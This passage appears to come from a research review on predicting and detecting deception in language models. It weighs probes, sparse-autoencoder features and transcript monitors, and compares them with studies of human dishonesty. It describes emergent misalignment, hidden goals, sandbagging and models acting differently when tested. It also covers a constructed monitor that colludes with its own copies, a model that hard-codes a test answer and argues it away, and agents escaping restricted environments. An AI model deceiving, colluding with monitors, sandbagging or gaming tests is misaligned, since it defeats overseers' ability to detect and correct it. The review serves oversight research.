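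Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) came closest to the full design in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on good or bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and on secure or insecure code. The copies trained on bad advice or insecure code also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, a copy trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

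The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most in the misaligned copies. From these, they kept the ten that most affected misalignment when artificially increased or reduced. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", separated the misaligned copies from the others by its average activity over 44 prompts, though a single prompt could be enough. In some cases, the researchers could use this feature to detect that a training procedure was causing misalignment before their behavioural test showed it.

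That early warning is the most promising result so far for forecasting a change of character. But it still falls short of a resting scan, because the researchers used the same 44 prompts to score misalignment, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They also chose the features using nine misaligned copies, which were among those the toxic persona feature then separated. This probably inflated the result only a little, since they found that a single misaligned copy was enough to identify the most relevant features.

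The score also measures malice and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, which need not involve deception. Wang and colleagues report that models that learned to exploit grading flaws while training on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. A feature that tracks general malice could miss models like these.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracted the original model's activations from a fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary text. The researchers then translated the average difference into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the samples were not about finance. They examined 33 fine-tuned models, including 20 that had learned false facts and six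 that had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game.

An AI agent with access to these readings was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. So the effects of training can be visible even when a model is doing something unrelated to it. The readings showed what the models had learned about, but the researchers did not relate them to how often the models deceived anyone. The method also needs the original model for comparison, which an outside evaluator may not have.

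These traces might be much weaker in a model that became deceptive during ordinary training. When the researchers mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the traces mostly disappeared. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training. A predictor built on narrowly fine-tuned models could learn to recognise the side effects of that fine-tuning.

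*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) uses more closely matched models. For each of five base models, the researchers fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers, keeping all other conditions the same, so a difference between the copies can't come from one having had more training. The researchers explicitly do not claim that the second copy knows the right answers. It may have come to believe the wrong ones, so it could be misinformed rather than dishonest. The study also can't show whether a reading predicts intermediate rates of deception, because the models were trained only to opposite extremes.

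### Why variants of one model are not independent cases

Fine-tuned variants take little compute to make, so a study could easily include hundreds of them. But variants of one base model start from the same parameters and share nearly everything the base model learned. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), this includes the directions that represent character traits. Persona vectors extracted early in the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, before it was trained as an assistant, still changed the finished assistant's behaviour in the expected way. If these directions persist through all later training, two variants of OLMo probably inherited the same ones.

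Suppose a study uses 40 variants, ten from each of four base models. Suppose also that variants of the same base model resemble one another closely, with a correlation of 0.8 both in the internal reading and in how often they deceive. For testing whether the reading predicts deception, the 40 variants are worth only about

40 / (1 + 9 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 6

independent models. With 40 independent models, a correlation of 0.31 would be significant at the 5% level. With six, it would have to reach 0.81. Researchers who ignored the family relationships would treat many chance correlations as discoveries.

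Cross-validation that leaves out one variant at a time can overstate how well a predictor would work on a new model family. If variants of one base model deceived about 60% of the time and variants of another about 20%, a predictor that could only recognise the base model would make good predictions for every variant left out, because the training set would include others from the same family. It would fail on a new family. Putting relatives in both the training and test sets made little difference in the brain studies that Rosenblatt and colleagues examined, but fine-tuned variants are likely to resemble each other much more closely than human twins do. Leaving out a whole family at a time is safer.

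Taking one model from each of the eight families that Hopkins and colleagues used gives a sample of only eight, so a correlation would need to reach about 0.71 to be significant. Detecting a true correlation of 0.4 would take about 47 independent models, or about 47 people in a brain study. Even models from different companies may not be fully independent, because they learn from much of the same internet text.

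Researchers can still use variants of one base model to study the narrower question of whether training that increases deception also changes the reading on neutral text. They can test this by randomly assigning different training to copies of the model, which nobody could do with people. The result would apply to that base model, and researchers would have to repeat the experiment on others to find out how general it is.

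### Whether a model has a stable tendency to deceive

A forecast from neutral text can work only if a model has some tendency that persists across situations. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) gives mixed evidence for this. It tested seven models on software tasks without adding any reward or pressure to deceive. Sixty tasks tested what the benchmark calls active deception and 60 tested passive deception, each in Chinese and English. GPT-5.5 deceived in 23% of its responses overall, but the rate was 2.5% on the active deception tasks and 44.2% on the passive ones.

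There were also large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 deceived in 3.3% of its responses to the active tasks and in none of its responses to the passive ones. The other five models, excluding GPT-5.5, averaged about 69% on the active tasks and 81% on the passive ones. A general tendency could explain why Opus 4.8 deceived less than those five on both kinds of task, but it can't explain the results for GPT-5.5. All the tasks come from software development, so they don't show whether the differences between models would persist elsewhere.

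A model's character, measured by its position on the assistant axis, can change quickly within a conversation and is closer to a passing state than to a trait. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations and found that models stayed close to their assistant character when users wanted help with coding or writing, but drifted away from it when users wanted emotional support or a philosophical discussion about AI. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's next position on the axis. The researchers conclude that this position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position.

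But a model can respond to its situation in a stable way even if its behaviour varies. The same pattern of drift appeared in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user. Similarly, a person may be reliably honest with friends but lie consistently about their taxes. For such a person or model, a list of lying rates for different situations is more informative than a single rate. Unlike a person, though, a model can behave like someone else entirely after a short instruction. One could therefore say that the tendency to deceive belongs to the character the model is playing, and that a model has as many propensities as it has characters. Forecasting then depends on which characters the model will play in use, and how often.

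A more basic doubt is whether models that act dishonestly have a dishonest character. A coding model may claim to have finished work that it hasn't, admit this as soon as the user points it out, and then do the same thing on the next task. A dishonest person would be more likely to hide the problem or make excuses. The model's behaviour looks more like a set of separate bad habits that its training happened to reward. If so, making one habit worse need not affect the others, and neutral text would contain no general sign of deceptiveness.

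Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault can change a model's character much more widely, is evidence against this view. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on bad advice about particular subjects, yet its character also changed on unrelated ones. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a new persona, such as a "bad boy". The change isn't always this broad, since the models that learned to exploit their graders became more deceptive without becoming malicious in general.

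Further training can also reverse the change. In the models trained on insecure code, about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment. Even a tendency this easy to suppress may count as a disposition. A model's parameters stay fixed while people are using it, so the tendency could last as long as that version of the model does.

Before recording any activations, researchers could find out how general the tendency to deceive is by measuring how often each of many independent models deceives in several unrelated situations. Suppose the rates in any two situations correlate at 0.3 across models, and only a shared general tendency causes this correlation. Each rate then correlates at √0.3 ≈ 0.55 with that tendency, so even a perfect measure of it would account for only 30% of the variance in how often models deceive in a new situation.

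## Whether internal measures add to questionnaires, past behaviour and transcripts

A brain scan or a probe is worth using only if it predicts deception better than evidence that is easier to collect, or improves the prediction when researchers add it to that evidence. For people, this evidence is a questionnaire or a record of past cheating. For language models, it is mainly the transcript, which another model can read.

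### Questionnaires

Speer scanned his participants at rest and had them fill in questionnaires on impulsivity, greed, creativity, moral values and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others). He built one predictor of honesty from the questionnaires, one from the scans and one from both, and tested all three on the same group of at most 18 people.

| Predictor | Correlation with actual honesty | People placed on the right side of the median |
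|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.14 | 54% |
| Resting connectivity | 0.40 | 63% |
| Both | 0.49 | 66% |

The last column is a calculation, not one of Speer's results. If predicted and actual honesty follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the probability of placing a person in the correct half of the group is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.40, this is 0.5 + 0.412/3.142 ≈ 0.63. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so using the scans would place about 13 more people in every 100 correctly. Identifying the most dishonest people is harder, since only about 27% of the tenth predicted to be most dishonest would actually belong to the most dishonest tenth.

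Speer concludes that connectivity significantly outperformed the questionnaires. However, he tested whether each predictor beat chance, which doesn't show that the two differ. In a group of 18, two equally good predictors with unrelated errors would show a gap at least this large more than 40% of the time. Only the combined predictor estimated people's actual scores significantly better than chance, but its lead over the scans alone is even smaller.

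In the larger sample, people who reported more sensation seeking or risk seeking cheated more, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.3. Surprisingly, so did people who said they were more sensitive to social norms. Speer suggests that some dishonest participants overstated how much they cared about norms. Such misreporting is the usual argument for using scans instead of questionnaires. But he didn't correct for the many correlations he ran, so the one with norm sensitivity could be due to chance.

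Speer's questionnaires also did not include Honesty-Humility, a personality scale on which low scorers tend to be unfair and corruptible. Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, single it out as a robust predictor of dishonesty, and they confirmed this in 1,916 people using two tasks that rewarded dishonesty. But Guo and Yin found that trait honesty was of limited use in predicting how people behaved across several tasks. These findings are compatible because a predictor can be robust but too weak to predict one person's behaviour well. In a sample of 1,916, even a correlation of 0.05 would be statistically significant.

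### Past cheating

A record of past cheating is a more obvious alternative to the scan than a questionnaire is. Speer compared connectivity only with questionnaires. Guo and Yin don't mention a comparison with past cheating in their abstract, although they could have made one by using each person's behaviour in one task to predict their behaviour in the others.

Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, measured dishonesty three times in 1,916 people, up to three years apart. Each time, people could gain by lying, and nobody could prove that a particular person had lied. The researchers varied the task, the size of the incentive, and whether people lied for money or to avoid tedious work. In most cases, they found strong consistency in people's dishonesty.

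They needed a new statistical model to show this, because they could not see the lies. Suppose people toss a coin privately on two occasions and earn a bonus each time they claim a win. In one group, the same 30% lie whenever they lose. In another, a different random 30% are prepared to lie each time. Both groups claim wins 65% of the time, but they differ in how many people claim two wins:

- If the same people lie each time, 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5% claim two wins.
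- If different people lie each time, 0.65² ≈ 42.3% do.

A sample of nearly 2,000 is large enough to detect this gap. But even in the perfectly consistent group, someone who claims one win has only a 46% chance of being a liar (0.30/0.65), and someone who claims two has a 63% chance. So one suspicious report isn't a good predictor, even when the underlying tendency is strongly consistent.

A task that identifies individual lies gives a more useful record. With 20 opportunities to cheat, Spot-the-Difference scores would have a reliability of about 0.90 in a group as varied as the group in Speer and colleagues' scanner study. If people's true cheating rates in two sessions correlated at ρ, their scores would correlate at 0.90ρ. The earlier session would then predict better than the scans, whose correlation was 0.40, if ρ was above 0.44, and Thielmann and colleagues' results suggest that it probably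 would be.

The scan could still add something to the record. Suppose past cheating correlates 0.6 with later cheating, and the scan correlates 0.4 with both. The best combination of the two would explain

(0.6² + 0.4² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 39%

of the variance in later cheating, a correlation of 0.62. This would raise the share of people on the right side of the median from about 70% to 71%, which is hard to justify at the price of a scan. The gain would be larger if the scan picked up something that past behaviour misses.

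Internal measures are most likely to add to past behaviour when the new situation differs from the old one. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), a summary of the study, Thielmann says that her team deliberately used situations with a similar structure, and warns against generalising too freely across situations. A resting scan might predict dishonesty in an unfamiliar situation better than past behaviour does, but to test this, researchers would have to compare the two on a task unlike the one in which the past behaviour was recorded.

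### Probes and models that read the transcript

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with transcript readers on AI agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. Some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No.", then "Yes.", and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

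The competing monitors were language models that read the agent's actions and rated how suspicious each step was. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best of these monitors had 0.977. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes also took far less compute to run.

The difference looks much bigger at a strict cut-off. For one agent, Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than Kimi K3, another large model, caught by reading the transcript. Both used cut-offs that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent steps. This advantage barely affects AUROC, which averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates. The range from 0% to 1% is only a hundredth of the total, so a 28-point gap there changes AUROC by at most 0.003.

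The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the readers saw neither the agent's written reasoning nor its system prompt, while the agent's activations could carry traces of the instruction to pursue the side task. The researchers partly controlled for this by counting as innocent any steps the agent took before it began the side task. They left out the written reasoning because they expect it to become less informative in future models.

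Readers detect deception better when they have the model's reasoning. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models that they had trained to hide something. A language model that read the tested models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for two probes and a detector based on the tested models' answer probabilities. This comparison favours the language model that read the reasoning, because the researchers had also used the reasoning to verify the lies.

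A capable language model can also detect lies in transcripts without special training. When Hopkins and colleagues prompted Qwen3-235B to judge whether a response was a lie, its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, well above what their smaller, fine-tuned detectors achieved on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Models were better at judging a transcript as if another AI had written it than at answering "Did you lie?" about themselves. But the fine-tuned detectors also worked from text, so these results don't show that reading transcripts works better than probing activations. Qwen's score may also be inflated because GPT-5, another language model, helped label the lies.

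Hollinsworth and colleagues cite other comparisons with mixed results. Panfilov and colleagues found that probes did at least as well as readers at spotting dishonest answers to unsafe requests, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that internal methods did not help an AI agent audit other models.

### When the transcript does not settle the answer

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) offers a general explanation for the mixed results, arguing that an internal measure can beat a transcript reader only on claims about the model that the transcript leaves open. A reader can check the conversation to see whether the model contradicted a document it had read, but the conversation may not reveal what the model was planning.

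Real readers miss evidence in transcripts that an ideal reader would find. In SHADE-Arena, the side-task actions were visible in the transcript, and a language model labelled each action by judging which task it served. The probes still caught more of the side-task actions than the readers did. An internal measure can therefore help even when the evidence is in the transcript, if the reader is too weak to find it or too expensive to use.

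Hidden goals are a clearer case for internal measures, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models with trained-in goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. On five of the eight, their probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997. However, reading the activations added little here, because a simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes" as the next word. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

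The same researchers asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers labelled the answers using Claude Haiku 4.5, which worked from the text and did not have the models' political training. The probes therefore have an advantage here only over readers with the same training, who would probably miss the falsehoods.

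Access to a model's internals also doesn't guarantee an accurate description of them. Denamganaï tested a tool that translates activations into English. The tool's description of an activation always fitted it better than descriptions of activations from other conversations did. But when the alternative was a fluent description with one false claim, the true description fitted better in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which could be chance (the standard error was 6.7 points). A person reading these descriptions could easily believe a false detail.

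### The case for internal methods and the case against

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that a transcript reader has to be both capable and trustworthy, and that few models will be both. The FAR.AI team built two models to show what could go wrong. The first monitors transcripts accurately, except that it always approves those in which a copy of itself helps with bioweapons. It recognises its own writing without any label. The second solves a programming problem by hard-coding the answer to a single test, then argues that it didn't need a general solution. Llama 3.1 8B accepted this argument even when warned to look for hard-coding.

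A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so a model cannot collude with it or persuade it. This is an advantage, but the team designed both models to misbehave, so their behaviour doesn't show how common such failures are. The team also cites an auditing game at Anthropic in which the group that could only talk to the model failed to find its hidden misbehaviour.

The main argument against probes is that they generalise badly, and the team accepts that this may be a bigger problem for probes than for language models that read transcripts. A language model can apply broad knowledge of the world to an unfamiliar lie, while a new probe is fitted only to its training examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues' much larger and more varied training set reduces this problem, and their probes were still improving at 153,000 examples.

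Models might also learn to hide information from a probe. The FAR.AI team expects that, during ordinary reinforcement learning, this will be harder than fooling someone who reads the transcripts, because training acts more directly on what a model writes than on its internal representations, and suppressing those representations tends to make the model less capable. This argument wouldn't apply if developers rewarded a model for low probe scores.

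How good a detector has to be depends on its purpose. Cooney and colleagues say a moderate signal is enough when the detector is one tool among many. They think detectors are far from being able to establish with 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal.

### False alarms when deception is rare

Even a very accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one response in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 responses:

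- 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the probe flags 999 of them.
- The probe is right in 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%.

On a test set where half the responses are deceptive, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. A developer who had seen only those results would greatly overestimate how reliable the alarms are when deception is rarer.

A catch rate of 95% may also be optimistic. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a rate of at least 95% for their probe on Llama 3.3 70B, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the cut-off. Correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73.2%. In the example, this would lower the share of correct alarms only from 9% to 7%. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For half of the alarms to be correct, the probe would have to flag only about 0.1% of honest responses.

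False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because agents take many steps. If each step of an honest 50-step task had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of these tasks would have at least one. The share would be lower if false alarms tended to occur in the same tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use. On BashArena's long tasks, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to keep false alarms down.

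False alarms also make it hard to estimate a model's propensity. If the deception rate doubled to two in 1,000, the number of alarms would rise from 1,094 to 1,188. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would have about the same effect.

Combining methods could help. A probe could check every response, and a language model could read only the 1% or so that the probe flags. Suppose the language model, like the probe, catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses. If its errors are unrelated to the probe's, it would keep about 90 of the lies and 10 of the false alarms, so 90% of the final alarms would be correct. But if it also flags half of the honest responses that the probe wrongly flags, only about 15% would be correct. Role-play is likely to cause false alarms in both, so developers would need to measure how much the errors overlap before relying on a combination.

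### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, scores from both transcripts and probes can be seriously misleading. Models can sometimes recognise tests, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses about who wrote Smith and colleagues' prompts suggest, but this doesn't necessarily change their behaviour.

Suppose model A deceives in 20% of the situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured deception rate would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%. Model B deceives 8% of the time and never recognises a test, so its measured rate would be 8%. A would rank as more honest on the test, although it deceives more than twice as often as B in real use.

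A probe applied to A's responses during the test would have the same problem, because an honest response contains no lie to detect. Researchers could instead ask A whether it ever deceives people and use a probe to check its denial. This works only if A represents its hidden behaviour while behaving well.

One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models shows how this could fail. They trained it to recommend renting computing power from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal, but only if the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer. With enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a 2% false-alarm rate. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials. The researchers suggest the character the model plays for free users may "believe" it has no such goal.

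If recognising a test changes a model's character in the same way, probing it during the test would also fail to detect the goal. The example is somewhat artificial because the researchers trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour with free users.

In another case, the probe did poorly on a model trained to underperform at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63, but this rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Including such an example helps with checking for a behaviour that someone already suspects, but less with discovering a new one.

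### What developers monitor now

Developers still rely mainly on text. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the most advanced monitoring as text classifiers and language models that review an agent's actions and written reasoning, and cite OpenAI's monitoring as an example. They also point to several cases in which developers accidentally put training pressure on the written reasoning, which could teach a model to leave incriminating plans out of it.

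Some systems built for production already use probes, though not to predict deception. Cunningham and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reads activations from several layers to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak detector is designed to flag harmful requests and answers, and a model can deceive someone in a conversation that contains neither.

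Hollinsworth and colleagues think developers' monitoring is inadequate, because AI agents have recently escaped from restricted environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. They don't know why developers weren't already using text monitors on these agents, but suspect cost was a factor. They recommend probes for any risky deployment, especially of models with strong hacking abilities. The incidents are a good reason to monitor agents more closely, but they don't show that a probe would have detected the agents' behaviour.

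Outsiders have little information about how well developers' own methods work. The FAR.AI team asks developers to publish more about how they check alignment during training, which internal tests they use for honesty, and any evidence on how monitoring performs at scale. It also wants to know whether speed, accuracy or the false-positive rate matters most when they choose a lie detector.
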